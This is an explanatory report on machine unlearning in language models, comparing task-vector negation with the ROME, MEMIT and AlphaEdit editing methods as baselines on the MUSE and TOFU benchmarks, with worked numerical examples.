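# Task-vector negation and locate-and-edit methods as baselines for language-model unlearning

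## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn, and what is a baseline?

Machine unlearning is the attempt to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data. The aim may be to remove a person's details, stop the model from reciting a publisher's books, or keep it from teaching someone how to build a weapon. Task-vector negation and locate-and-edit methods both attempt this with little compute. Task-vector negation trains a model further on the unwanted data, records how its weights changed, and subtracts that change from the original weights. A locate-and-edit method finds the layers where a model recalls a particular fact and overwrites the fact there. Researchers often use both as baselines, the simple methods that a new one should outperform.

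### Why nobody can just delete the data

A language model is a long list of numbers, called weights. The models discussed most often in this report have about seven billion. Given some text, the model uses its weights to compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Training repeatedly makes small changes to the weights so that the tokens that come next in the training text become more probable. Developers do most of this in one long run, called pretraining, which produces the base model. Fine-tuning is a much shorter round of the same procedure on a smaller collection of text chosen for a particular purpose.

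No single weight in a language model stores a particular sentence. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that nobody can find a training example in a model's weights and erase it, as an operator can with a row in a database. A developer can instead remove the document from the training data and train a new model from scratch.

The forget set is the data to be unlearned, and the retain set is the data whose knowledge must survive. The target model has learned both sets, while the retrained model has learned only the retain set. By the field's standard, an unlearning method succeeds to the extent that the model it produces behaves like the retrained model, on any text and by any measure. The retrained model can still guess some answers about the forget set correctly, so a method that drives every score on that set to zero also fails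 to match it.

Retraining is the standard, but developers almost never do it because of the expense. The survey *Machine Unlearning in Generative AI* (Liu, Dou and colleagues, 2024) calls it "often prohibitively expensive", and Bogen and colleagues add that thousands of people might each ask for a deletion. Even if a developer batched the requests, it would have to retrain repeatedly. An approximate method can take much less time. The unlearning benchmark *MUSE* (Lee, Huang and colleagues, 2024) timed the extra fine-tuning that task-vector negation needs at 4.14 seconds per step on eight graphics processors. At that rate, ten passes over a forget set of 0.8 million tokens take less than ten minutes.

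The benchmarks do not repeat pretraining to get their reference model. Their "retrained" model is the base model fine-tuned on the retain set alone, and their target model is the same base model fine-tuned on the forget and retain sets together. This works only if the base model was never trained on the forget set, which is why both benchmarks described below choose their text carefully. Fine-tuning also means that the target model learned the unwanted data recently and in a few passes, which may make that data easier or harder to remove than data learned during pretraining.

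### Three purposes, three things that must vanish

Unlearning personal data means removing a fact about a person. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, the other benchmark, have in mind a private individual who appears in a single Wikipedia article and would rather not have a chatbot answer questions about them. European data-protection law gives people a right to erasure, though how far it applies to trained models is disputed. The same fact can be worded in many ways, such as "She was born in Lyon" and "a native of Lyon", and a model that fails on one phrasing but succeeds on another has not forgotten it. Maini and colleagues limit their aim to people who are rare in the training data, and they doubt that forgetting a former president or a pop star even has a clear meaning.

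Copyright primarily concerns the wording of a text, so the worry is verbatim memorisation, where a model given the opening of a passage continues it word for word. A model could lose that ability and still answer questions about the plot. Lee and colleagues want the model to lose both abilities, because they assume that an author who wants their books removed from a model wants this too. Copyright itself may not require that much.

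Hazardous knowledge is harder to specify, because the target is a capability. Bogen and colleagues contrast a specific paper on designing novel viruses, which a developer can remove from the training data, with the general question of how to synthesise a toxic molecule, which no single document contains. Because models generalise, one that has never seen a dangerous paper may still work out the answer from chemistry that everybody wants it to keep, so even the retrained model is not guaranteed to lack the capability. WMDP, the usual benchmark, tests whether a model can still answer multiple-choice questions on such topics.

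Bogen and colleagues also distinguish removal, which takes the influence of the data out of the weights, from suppression, which keeps certain content out of the output. Neither guarantees the other. A model could still draw something very like Spiderman after its developer had removed every copyrighted picture of him, and a model that declines to answer may still have the answer in its weights.

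### MUSE and TOFU

MUSE (Machine Unlearning Six-Way Evaluation) uses real text of the kind that copyright owners sue over, while TOFU (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) uses text about fictional people.

| | MUSE, News | MUSE, Books | TOFU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget set | BBC articles, 0.8M tokens | Harry Potter novels, 1.1M tokens | questions on 2, 10 or 20 of 200 invented authors |
| Retain set | other BBC articles, 1.6M tokens | articles from a Harry Potter fan wiki, 0.5M tokens | questions on the remaining authors |
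| Base model | LLaMA-2 7B | ICLM-7B | Llama-2-7B or Phi-1.5 |

For the news half of MUSE, Lee and colleagues collected articles published after August 2023, when LLaMA-2 was already out. For the books they chose ICLM-7B because its pretraining data did not include the novels. They put the fan wiki in the retain set because the unlearned model should lose the novels but keep general knowledge of their world. For each corpus, GPT-4 wrote questions from excerpts of the text, and they kept only the questions whose answers appeared word for word in the excerpt. They also set aside a hold-out set of similar text that no version of the model has trained on.

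TOFU consists of 4,000 question-answer pairs written by GPT-4, twenty for each invented author. Its three tasks remove 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors (40, 200 or 400 questions). In a trial run with a loose prompt, GPT-4 gave most of the authors birth years in the 1970s and filled their book titles with "echoes", "shadows" and "tides". Maini and colleagues then specified details such as each author's birthplace, genre and parents' professions in advance, so that the fine-tuning data would be the only source of what the model later had to forget.

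*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) calls TOFU the "de facto testbed" for unlearning in language models, and *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still uses it with the original two models, both from 2023. Results from either benchmark therefore describe small models with recently added knowledge.

### How the benchmarks keep score

Most of the scores use ROUGE-L, which measures the overlap between two texts by finding the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. Recall is the length of that sequence divided by the length of the correct text, and precision is its length divided by the length of the model's text. TOFU uses recall, while MUSE uses F1, the harmonic mean of the two, and reports it on a scale of 0 to 100.

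A wrong answer can get a high ROUGE-L score. One TOFU answer, paraphrased, is "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Historical Fiction." The wrong answer "Carmen Montenegro's primary literary genre is Romance" contains six of the eight words in the correct answer, so its recall is 0.75 even though the only fact in it is false. Llama-2-7B scored 0.36 on questions about TOFU's fictitious authors before any fine-tuning and 0.98 afterward.

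MUSE measures **verbatim memorisation** by giving the model the opening tokens of each passage from the forget set and computing ROUGE-L between its continuation and the true one, averaged over passages. **Knowledge memorisation** is the average ROUGE-L between the model's answers to questions about the forget set and the correct answers. Both scores should fall to the retrained model's level, which is well above zero (20.8 for verbatim memorisation on the news articles). MUSE measures utility, the knowledge that should survive, by scoring answers to questions about the retain set in the same way.

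**Privacy leakage** asks whether an outsider could tell that the forget set was ever in the training data. Text that a model has trained on tends to look unusually probable to it, and a membership inference attack exploits the difference. Lee and colleagues run such an attack on passages from the forget set and the hold-out set and summarise how well it separates them by the AUC, a number between 0 and 1 where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. The score compares the unlearned model with the retrained one:

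PrivLeak = (AUC of unlearned model − AUC of retrained model) / AUC of retrained model

On the news articles, the retrained model has an AUC of 0.47. The target model's AUC is close to 0 because it assigns much higher probability to the forget set than to the hold-out set, so its leakage is about −100%. A large negative value indicates under-forgetting and a large positive value indicates over-forgetting, which Lee and colleagues call under-unlearning and over-unlearning. Over-forgetting makes the passages abnormally improbable, which exposes them just as reliably. MUSE accepts leakage between −5% and 5%.

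TOFU instead uses the **truth ratio**. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the right answer and five wrong answers on the same template. The truth ratio is the average probability the model gives the wrong answers divided by the probability it gives the paraphrase, with each probability adjusted for the answer's length. A model that knows the fact has a low ratio. A model that doesn't know it gives the wrong answers and the paraphrase similar probabilities, so its ratio is close to 1.

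**Forget quality** compares the truth ratios of the unlearned model on the forget set with those of the retrained model. The score is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. A high score is good because it means the test did not detect a difference between the models, while a score below 0.05 means it did. When a Llama-2-7B that had learned all 200 authors was compared with one that had learned only 180, the score on the other 20 authors was about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹. A test on the 40 questions of the 1% task detects a given difference less readily than one on the 400 questions of the 10% task, so a forget quality of 0.1 is weaker evidence on the 1% task that the models match.

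**Model utility** in TOFU is the harmonic mean of nine scores: the probability of the right answer, ROUGE-L recall and a rescaled truth ratio, each measured on the retain set, on questions about real authors and on general facts about the world. Maini and colleagues use the harmonic mean because one very low score pulls it down sharply. For example, eight scores of 0.9 and one of 0.01 have an ordinary average of 0.80 but a harmonic mean of 0.08.

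**Extraction strength** came later to both benchmarks, through Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared software library for unlearning tests. It measures how much of an answer the tester must supply before the model completes the rest exactly, always taking the most probable next token:

ES = 1 − k/T

Here T is the length of the answer in tokens, and k is the length of the shortest opening the model needs to produce the rest. If the model gives the whole answer from the question alone, the score is 1. If it needs the first five tokens of a 20-token answer as a prompt, the score is 0.75.

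Dorna and colleagues tested twelve such metrics on TOFU's 10% task with a one-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. They trained 30 models that had seen the forget set in some form and 30 that had not, and checked how well each metric told them apart. They also checked whether a good score held up after further training on the forget set, or after rounding the weights to four bits, which adds no knowledge. Extraction strength scored best overall at 0.85, while plain ROUGE ranked in the lower half at 0.70. The membership attacks told the two groups of models apart well, but their results often changed after the rounding, which is a reason for some caution about MUSE's leakage scores. Extraction strength can also miss knowledge that a model retains. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) shows that if a model persistently gets only the last token of an answer wrong, the exact match always fails and the score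 is 0, even though everything before that token is intact.

### What a baseline is for

A score on these tests means little unless it is compared with the score of a baseline, a simple method that takes little work to apply. If a new method halves verbatim copying, for example, whether that is an achievement depends on how much the baseline reduces it. Progress is measured as the difference between the two, so a poor baseline inflates it.

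A poorly tuned baseline can make a new unlearning method look better than it is. If the baseline is applied too weakly, the model retains the forget set, and the new method seems more effective at forgetting. If it is applied too strongly, it damages the model's other abilities, which the new method then seems better at preserving. To avoid both problems, researchers can tune the baseline as thoroughly as the new method. Dorna and colleagues gave each of the eight methods they compared on the TOFU benchmark 27 tuning trials, reasoning that tuning can considerably improve even simple baselines.

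The choice of score matters as much. In Dorna and colleagues' comparison, gradient difference, which raises the model's error on the forget set while keeping it low on the retain set, had the best forgetting score, 0.97. But it came last overall, at 0.009, because it over-forgot so badly that a membership attack could detect the damage. Dorna and colleagues warn that other reasonable ways of combining the same scores produce quite different rankings.

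Neither task-vector negation nor any locate-and-edit method is among those eight. The papers that test them use their own tuning rules. MUSE, for instance, sets the strength of each method by monitoring its score on the retain set, with the retrained model's score as the floor.

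## How does subtracting a task vector make a model forget?

In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic*, Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues (2022) called the weight changes that fine-tuning produces a "task vector". Adding this vector to the original model's weights gives the model the new skill. They tested whether subtracting it removes a skill.

For unlearning, the vector is the difference between the weights after and before fine-tuning on the unwanted data:

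τ = θ_fine-tuned − θ_original

Here θ stands for all of a model's weights and τ for the task vector. The developer then multiplies τ by the negation coefficient, λ, and subtracts the result from the original model:

θ_new = θ_original − λτ

Suppose fine-tuning on the unwanted data raises one weight from 0.50 to 0.56. The weight's entry in τ is 0.06, so subtracting τ with a coefficient of 0.5 lowers the weight from 0.50 to 0.47. Subtraction moves the model in the opposite direction from fine-tuning.

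Fine-tuning is the only training required. Trying another coefficient takes one more subtraction and a test of the resulting model. The two models must have the same architecture, and Ilharco and colleagues used only models fine-tuned from the same starting weights.

### Tests on image classifiers and toxic text

Most of the original tests used CLIP, a family of models that match images to text descriptions. Ilharco and colleagues chose eight classification tasks, including handwritten digits, traffic signs, satellite photographs and makes of car. For each task they fine-tuned CLIP for 2,000 steps and subtracted the resulting vector. They measured accuracy on that task and on ImageNet, a general photograph collection used as a control. They tried coefficients from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05 and kept the largest one that preserved at least 95% of the original ImageNet accuracy.

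In the largest model, ViT-L/14, average accuracy on the eight tasks fell by 45.8 percentage points, while ImageNet accuracy fell by 2.6. The ImageNet loss is small partly because the selection rule excluded any coefficient that did more than slight damage, so how much the model forgot within that limit is more informative. As a control, Ilharco and colleagues also subtracted random vectors scaled to match the task vector's length in every layer. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by the same 2.6 points but average accuracy on the eight tasks by only 3.9, so the task vector's direction matters, not just its size.

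"Editing Models with Task Arithmetic" also tests subtraction on GPT-2, a family of language models from 2019. The researchers fine-tuned each model for five epochs (full passes through the data) on online comments with a toxicity score above 0.8, then subtracted the resulting change in weights, multiplied by a coefficient. To measure toxicity, they generated 1,000 texts from a provocative opening and ran an automatic classifier on them. As a control, they measured perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is how badly a model predicts the next token. They used the largest coefficient that kept perplexity within 0.5 of its original value.

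| | CLIP ViT-L/14: accuracy on the eight tasks | CLIP ViT-L/14: accuracy on ImageNet | GPT-2 Large: toxic texts | GPT-2 Large: perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 64.8% | 75.5% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Fine-tuned on the unwanted data | 94.0% | 72.6% | 57% | 16.6 |
| Task vector subtracted | 19.0% | 72.9% | 0.8% | 16.9 |
| Random vector | 60.9% | 72.9% | 4.8% | 16.4 |
| Gradient ascent | 3.9% | 16.3% | 0.0% | over 10¹⁰ |

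Subtraction also did better than fine-tuning GPT-2 Large on harmless comments. Fine-tuning left 1.8% of texts toxic and raised perplexity to 17.2. Subtraction had a weaker effect in smaller models, reducing the share of toxic texts from 4.3% to 1.8% in GPT-2 Medium and from 3.7% to 2.5% in GPT-2 Small.

The last row of the table shows the results for gradient ascent, which runs training in reverse, changing the weights so that the correct outputs become less probable. It removed the unwanted behaviour but also destroyed the model's other abilities. This comparison favours subtraction, because Ilharco and colleagues tuned the coefficient for the task vector but ran gradient ascent at full strength. In an appendix, they gave gradient ascent a similar adjustment on the image tasks by choosing weights part of the way between the original model and the gradient-ascent model. It then gave a better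 trade-off between forgetting and ImageNet accuracy than subtraction did.

These experiments also differ from unlearning as the benchmarks define it. Ilharco and colleagues did not compare any edited model with one that had never learned the task. On handwritten digits, the edited ViT-L/14 was right 2.7% of the time, while a model that could not read digits would be right about 10% of the time by guessing, so this is over-forgetting by the standard of the retrained model. Toxicity is a general way of writing, so making a model less toxic does not show that subtraction can remove a particular document.

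### Two recipes for language models

In MUSE and TOFU, the task vector can start from either the base model or the target model, and researchers have used both.

Recipe A starts from the target model. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned the target model on the forget set for ten more epochs to get the reinforced model, and then computed:

unlearned model = target − (reinforced − target)

This is the original formula with a coefficient of 1. *Avoiding Copyright Infringement via Large Language Model Unlearning* (2024) and *Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* (2025) both describe a baseline of this form, in which the vector is the change in weights from the same model it is then subtracted from.

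Recipe B starts from the base model. Cai, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Per-parameter Task Arithmetic for Unlearning in Large Language Models*, fine-tuned the base model on the forget set alone and computed:

unlearned model = target − (forget-only − base)

They used the base model as the reference point to get a "purer" vector, and they describe the difference from MUSE as slight. But it can be large, as in this invented example. Suppose a model has only two weights, which are (1.0, 2.0) in the base model. Training on the forget and retain sets together changes them to (1.4, 1.7) in the target model.

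Under recipe B, the researcher fine-tunes the base model on the forget set and gets (1.3, 2.0). The task vector is (0.3, 0), and subtracting it from the target model gives (1.1, 1.7). The first weight loses most of what it gained in training. The second weight, which the forget set did not affect, keeps its new value.

Under recipe A, the researcher fine-tunes the target model instead. The target model already predicts the forget set well, so further training has little error to correct. It moves the weights only to (1.41, 1.7). The task vector is (0.01, 0), and subtracting it gives (1.39, 1.7), which is almost the same as the target model's weights. Matching recipe B would take a coefficient of 30, which would also multiply any noise in the vector by 30.

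Like recipe A, the original experiments by Ilharco and colleagues computed each task vector relative to the model they then edited. They still got large effects because fine-tuning had changed their models' behaviour a lot. For example, it raised the share of GPT-2 Large's texts that were toxic from 4.8% to 57%. Across their image tasks, subtraction lowered accuracy most where fine-tuning had raised it most. They warn that the technique works less well when a model already strongly shows the behaviour to be removed. This applies to a target model that has memorised its forget set, and on MUSE's news articles recipe A reduced verbatim memorisation only from 58.4 to 57.2.

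Recipe B avoids this problem, but it needs a base model that was not trained on the forget set. The benchmarks provide one by design. If a developer wants to remove a book that was part of the pretraining data, no such model exists, because the model had only random weights before pretraining. Recipe A needs only the target model and a copy of the book.

### What the subtraction assumes

A model's loss on some text is its prediction error there, and training lowers it. The gradient g lists, for each weight, how steeply the loss rises as that weight increases. If the step λτ is small enough for the loss to change along a roughly straight line, then:

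loss(θ − λτ) ≈ loss(θ) − λ(τ · g)

The term τ · g is the sum of each entry of τ multiplied by the matching entry of g. Fine-tuning on the forget set moves the weights in a direction that lowers the loss on that set, so τ · g is negative for the forget set and subtracting τ raises the loss. If adding τ would lower the loss by 0.5, subtracting it should raise the loss by about 0.5. The retain set is unaffected only if τ · g is close to zero when g is the gradient of the retain set's loss. Subtraction therefore relies on the loss being roughly linear over the step, and on the step being nearly perpendicular to any direction that matters for the retain set.

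Ilharco and colleagues cite two earlier findings to support the assumption of linearity. Performance improves steadily along the straight line between a model's weights before and after training, and the linear approximation becomes more accurate late in training, which is when fine-tuning happens. This evidence is indirect, because negation moves the weights past the starting end of that line, away from the trained model. Smaller training steps, which come from a lower learning rate, seem to help. When the researchers added pairs of task vectors, a higher learning rate reduced the combined model's accuracy more sharply than that of the individual fine-tuned models.

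The same formula explains why recipe A has so little effect. Once a model has fitted the forget set closely, its loss there is near a minimum and the gradient is close to zero. The term λ(τ · g) is then also close to zero, so any increase in loss has to come from the curvature of the loss, which has little effect over a tiny step.

Who's Harry Potter, another method in MUSE, avoids the assumption about weights by subtracting probabilities. For each next token, it takes the target model's probability and subtracts a multiple of how much higher the reinforced model's probability is. The target model's weights stay the same, so this suppresses the text without removing anything from the model.

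The evidence that task vectors are nearly orthogonal comes from their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Ilharco and colleagues computed it for the vectors from their image tasks, and most pairs were close to 0. The highest values were for related tasks, such as handwritten digits, house numbers and traffic signs, all of which involve reading digits. The researchers suggest that they can add the vectors together with little interference because the vectors are nearly orthogonal.

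A low cosine similarity is weak evidence that two sets of data are separate, because two random vectors with millions of entries are almost always nearly perpendicular. Subtraction instead needs the vector to be perpendicular to the gradient of the retain set's loss. Cai and colleagues compared the vector with this gradient on TOFU's 1% task, for the 30 weights with the largest entries in the negated vector. For most of them, subtraction moved the weight in the direction that increases the loss on the retain set. Thirty weights are a tiny sample, but they are the ones that subtraction changes most. A smaller coefficient reduces both the damage and the forgetting, so Cai and colleagues scale each weight's entry separately.

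Recipe B also assumes that the forget and retain sets make separate, additive contributions to the target model. *Unmerge* (Tang, Tan and Khanna, 2026) states that training on both sets together is not additive. In the two-weight example, suppose training on the retain set alone would have moved the first weight to 1.25, because both sets teach some of the same things. The retrained model would be (1.25, 1.7). Recipe B gives (1.1, 1.7), where the first weight is too low because the recipe also subtracts the part of the change that the retain set would have caused by itself.

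### A theorem about what survives

Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vector Bases*, prove a limit on how much negation can harm other tasks. They start with a base model and fine-tune it separately on several tasks, so that each task has its own vector. They assume that every fine-tuning run has converged, meaning that the gradient of its loss is zero, and that no vector has a squared length greater than C. They also assume that the loss near each fine-tuned model curves no more sharply than a constant L allows, and that the coefficient is between 0 and 1. Let ε be the highest cosine similarity between any two of the vectors, ignoring its sign. If a developer subtracts the vector for one task from the base model, then for every other task:

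loss after subtraction − loss of the base model ≤ L × C × (3/2 + ε)

The proof compares the edited model and the base model with the model fine-tuned on the other task. The edited model's weights differ from the fine-tuned model's by a vector whose squared length is at most 2C(1 + ε). The gradient is zero at the fine-tuned model and the curvature is limited, so the edited model's loss is higher by at most L/2 times that squared length, or LC(1 + ε). For the same reason, the base model's loss is within LC/2 of the fine-tuned model's. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

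The bound is more reassuring when its constants are small. Zeng and colleagues illustrate a companion theorem, about adding vectors, with L = 1, C = 4 and ε = 0.2. With those values, negation could raise the loss on another task by as much as 6.8. A classifier that guesses at random among ten options has a loss of only about 2.3, so the model could lose the other task completely without violating the theorem. Overlap between the tasks changes the limit surprisingly little. With the same L and C, the limit is 6 if the vectors are exactly perpendicular and 10 if they point the same way.

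The theorem bounds the loss only on the other tasks, so it does not show that the model forgets anything. It also assumes a base model with a separate vector for each task, whereas the target model in unlearning has learned the forget and retain sets together.

Zeng and colleagues note that ε can be as high as 1, so the theorem still holds when two tasks overlap completely. But its guarantee is then weakest, and it does not show that knowledge common to the forget and retain sets will survive. Overlap is normal in the unlearning benchmarks. MUSE draws both sets of news articles from the BBC, and TOFU's authors all have the same kind of biography.

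### Adapters and cleaner vectors

Developers often fine-tune a large model by training a small add-on, a low-rank adapter, while the original weights stay fixed. For a weight matrix W, the adapter is a pair of much smaller matrices, B and A, and the model uses W + BA in place of W. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix W contains about 16.8 million numbers. A rank-8 adapter for it, where B has eight columns and A has eight rows, contains 65,536.

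The product BA is the whole change that fine-tuning made to W, so it is that matrix's part of the task vector. To negate it, the developer replaces W with W − λBA. Flipping the signs of both B and A leaves BA unchanged, because the minus signs cancel, so the developer must flip only one. Liu and colleagues describe this as the adapter version of task-vector negation, except that it changes only the parts of the model that have adapters. Both recipes work with adapters, under the same assumptions. An adapter trained on a target model that already knows the forget set will still record very little.

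Other methods try to remove the irrelevant parts of the vector before subtracting it. *NegMerge* (2024) fine-tunes several models on the forget set with different training settings and compares the resulting vectors. If a weight's entry has the same sign in all of them, NegMerge uses the average. Otherwise, it sets the entry to zero. For example, entries of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.3, while entries of 0.1, −0.1 and 0.2 become 0. This assumes that entries with inconsistent signs reflect the training settings more than the data. But a consistent sign does not show that an entry matters only for the forget set. If the forget and retain sets both teach a model to write like a BBC journalist, the weights involved would probably move in the same direction in every run, and NegMerge would subtract that skill too.

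Unmerge deals with the overlap directly and does not need a forget-only model. Tang and colleagues run the target model on both sets and record each layer's inputs. They find the few directions that account for most of the variation in the forget set's inputs, and do the same for the retain set. They then fit a vector within the forget set's directions to the change from the base model to the target model, penalizing any effect along the retain set's directions and the vector's overall size. This calculation takes less than a second. Most of their tests used image classifiers, and they describe their one experiment on a language model, the three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, as preliminary.

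The method works only if the forget set has directions of its own. Tang and colleagues find that a random selection of individual training examples does not, so Unmerge cannot remove it, and they limit the method to whole concepts, such as a class of images or a type of behaviour. *Digital Forgetting in Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, similarly concludes that task vectors suit broad changes to what a model can do but cannot make it forget discrete facts or specific sequences of tokens. This is consistent with the original experiments, where the vectors represented whole tasks such as reading digits or writing abusive comments. Removing a single fact, such as where a particular person was born, requires a much more specific change to the weights.

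## How do ROME and MEMIT edit a fact, and how does an edit become a deletion?

Locate-and-edit methods try to change specific facts by using a formula to calculate new weights for one or several layers. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact by editing one layer. MEMIT (Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer) followed later that year and can change thousands of facts at once. Both methods replace one fact with another, so a developer who uses them for unlearning has to decide what the model should output instead of the unwanted fact.

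### Finding the layer

ROME represents a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "the Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". The fact counts as known if the model predicts the object from the subject and relation. An edit changes the predicted object, for example to "Paris". It works in one direction only, so the edited model may still output "the Space Needle" when prompted for a landmark in Seattle, and changing that output takes another edit.

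For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called a hidden state, which it updates layer by layer. Each layer adds the results of two calculations to the hidden state. Attention brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network works on each token separately. The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the last token.

Meng and colleagues looked for the decisive hidden states using causal tracing, which runs the same prompt through the model three times. In the first run, they record every hidden state as the model processes the prompt normally. In the second, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which makes "Seattle" much less probable. In the third, they add the noise again but restore one hidden state from the first run, at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that hidden state carried information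 the model needs to recall the fact.

Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, completes correctly. On average, the model gave the right object a probability of 27.0%, and the noise lowered this by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the hidden state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 of those points. At the same token, restoring the output of the feed-forward networks in ten neighbouring layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. They concluded that the feed-forward networks in the middle layers retrieve stored information about a subject once the model has processed the whole name, and that attention later copies this information to the end of the prompt.

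### One layer as a key-value store

A feed-forward network multiplies its input by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix, W. ROME changes only W. The input to W is called the key, k, and the output is called the value, Wk. In this view the layer resembles a lookup table, where the key for the Space Needle retrieves a value that encodes its properties, including its city. But all the entries share the same weights, so changing one can alter the others.

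To get the key, Meng and colleagues put 50 short random texts before the subject's name and averaged the vectors that entered W at the last token of the name. To get the new value, v, they searched for a vector that would make the model predict "Paris" if it replaced the layer's output at that token. The search also penalises any change in what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats it as the same kind of thing. The weights stay fixed until the search ends. ROME then replaces W with W′:

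W′ = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

v − Wk is the gap between the new value and the one W currently returns. C summarises the keys the layer normally receives. To estimate it, the researchers ran the model on Wikipedia text, multiplied each key by its own transpose, and combined the results. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row. The denominator is a single number. The numerator is a column times a row, which makes a matrix the same size as W with a rank of one, and this rank gives the method its name.

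Multiplying W′ by k cancels the denominator and leaves Wk + (v − Wk), which is v. The subject's key now retrieves exactly the new value. For any other key j, the output changes by:

(v − Wk) × (C⁻¹k)ᵀj / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

Every other key gets the same correction, multiplied by a number that depends on how much the key overlaps with k.

The formula comes from a least-squares problem. The existing keys form the columns of a matrix K and their values the columns of a matrix V, with C = KKᵀ. Meng and colleagues assume that training has made W the best fit to these pairs, which means WC = VKᵀ. This is an idealisation, because real training does not fit W in this way. The edited matrix W′ is the best fit among the matrices that also map k to v. That condition adds one term, giving W′C = VKᵀ + Λkᵀ, where Λ is an unknown column. Subtracting the first equation from the second gives (W′ − W)C = Λkᵀ, so W′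 = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ. The requirement that W′k = v then determines Λ.

### An edit worked by hand

Suppose a layer has two inputs and two outputs. Let W = [[2, 0], [0, 1]], where each inner bracket is a row, and let C be the identity matrix, so multiplying by C changes nothing. The subject's key is k = (1, 0), and the new value is v = (0, 1).

The old matrix returns Wk = (2, 0), so the correction v − Wk is (−2, 1). C⁻¹k is (1, 0), and the denominator is 1. The column (−2, 1) times the row (1, 0) is [[−2, 0], [1, 0]]. Adding this to W gives W′ = [[0, 0], [1, 1]], which returns (0, 1) for the subject's key, as intended.

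The key (0, 1) has no overlap with k, so its output stays at (0, 1) after the edit. The key (0.6, 0.8) overlaps with k, and its output moves from (1.2, 0.8) to (0, 1.4). This unintended change is 60% of the full correction, because the key's first number is 0.6. If (1, 0) stands for the Space Needle and (0.6, 0.8) for another Seattle landmark, the edit also damages the model's recall of the other landmark. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found this kind of damage in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model from 2021, where scores on neighbouring facts declined continuously as edits accumulated.

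C is supposed to limit the damage. Suppose the sample text contains the keys (1, 0) and (0, 1) once each and the key (0.6, 0.8) nine times. C is then [[4.24, 4.32], [4.32, 6.76]]. With this C, the output for the common key (0.6, 0.8) moves only to about (1.02, 0.89), but the output for (0, 1), which the earlier edit did not change, moves to (1.28, 0.36). A real layer has thousands of dimensions and so much more room to avoid such conflicts. Even so, ROME protects keys that are common in the sample text more than rare ones.

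### MEMIT: many facts and several layers

ROME requires an exact match for one new fact. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, replaced this with a compromise. MEMIT finds the matrix with the smallest total squared error over the old and new pairs together. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this as the main difference between the two methods: ROME imposes the new fact as an equality, while MEMIT only counts failure to learn it as an error. This is what allows MEMIT to add many facts in one calculation. The change to W is:

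Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

K₁ contains the new keys side by side, and R contains the correction for each one. C₀ is the average of each ordinary key times its transpose, multiplied by a constant, typically 15,000, that sets how heavily the old facts count. Increasing the constant protects the old facts more and makes the new ones harder to install.

With one new fact and C₀ as the identity matrix, MEMIT makes exactly half of ROME's change in the two-number example. The edited W maps the subject's key to (1, 0.5), halfway between the old and new values, and the output for (0.6, 0.8) moves half as far as it did under ROME. The edit gets closer to the new value when the subject's key points in a direction that ordinary keys seldom use, because changing W in that direction has little effect on the old facts.

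MEMIT also spreads each edit over several layers. Causal tracing on GPT-J suggested that layers 3 to 8 all contribute to recalling facts. For each new fact, MEMIT first searches for a hidden state at layer 8 that would make the model predict the new object. It then edits the layers in order. The edit to layer 3 is meant to close a sixth of the gap between the current and desired hidden states, the edit to layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until the edit to layer 8 closes the rest. MEMIT reruns the model after editing each layer, because the edit changes the keys in all the later ones. Meng and colleagues edited up to 10,000 facts this way in GPT-J, and also tested the method on GPT-NeoX, which has 20 billion parameters.

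### AlphaEdit: staying out of the way

Like MEMIT, *AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang et al., 2024) calculates a change to W for a batch of facts, but it confines the change to directions that existing knowledge does not use. It collects the keys of 100,000 random Wikipedia facts in a matrix K₀, splits the space of possible keys into perpendicular directions, and measures how strongly K₀ uses each one. A matrix P keeps the part of any vector in the unused directions and removes the rest. Replacing a change Δ with ΔP gives ΔPK₀ = 0, so the edited matrix returns the same values as before for all the keys in K₀.

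The full formula for the change is:

Δ = RK₁ᵀP(KₚKₚᵀP + K₁K₁ᵀP + I)⁻¹

Kₚ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the formula is also meant to preserve, and I is the identity matrix, which keeps the change small. P depends only on the preserved knowledge, so the developer can calculate it once and reuse it for every edit.

The table applies the three formulas to the two-number example. ROME and MEMIT use the identity matrix for C and C₀, while AlphaEdit preserves the key (0.6, 0.8).

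| Key | Output before the edit | ROME | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the key being edited | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0.5) | (1.22, 0.39) |
| (0.6, 0.8), a related key | (1.2, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) | (0.6, 1.1) | (1.2, 0.8) |
| (0, 1), another key | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0.59, 0.71) |

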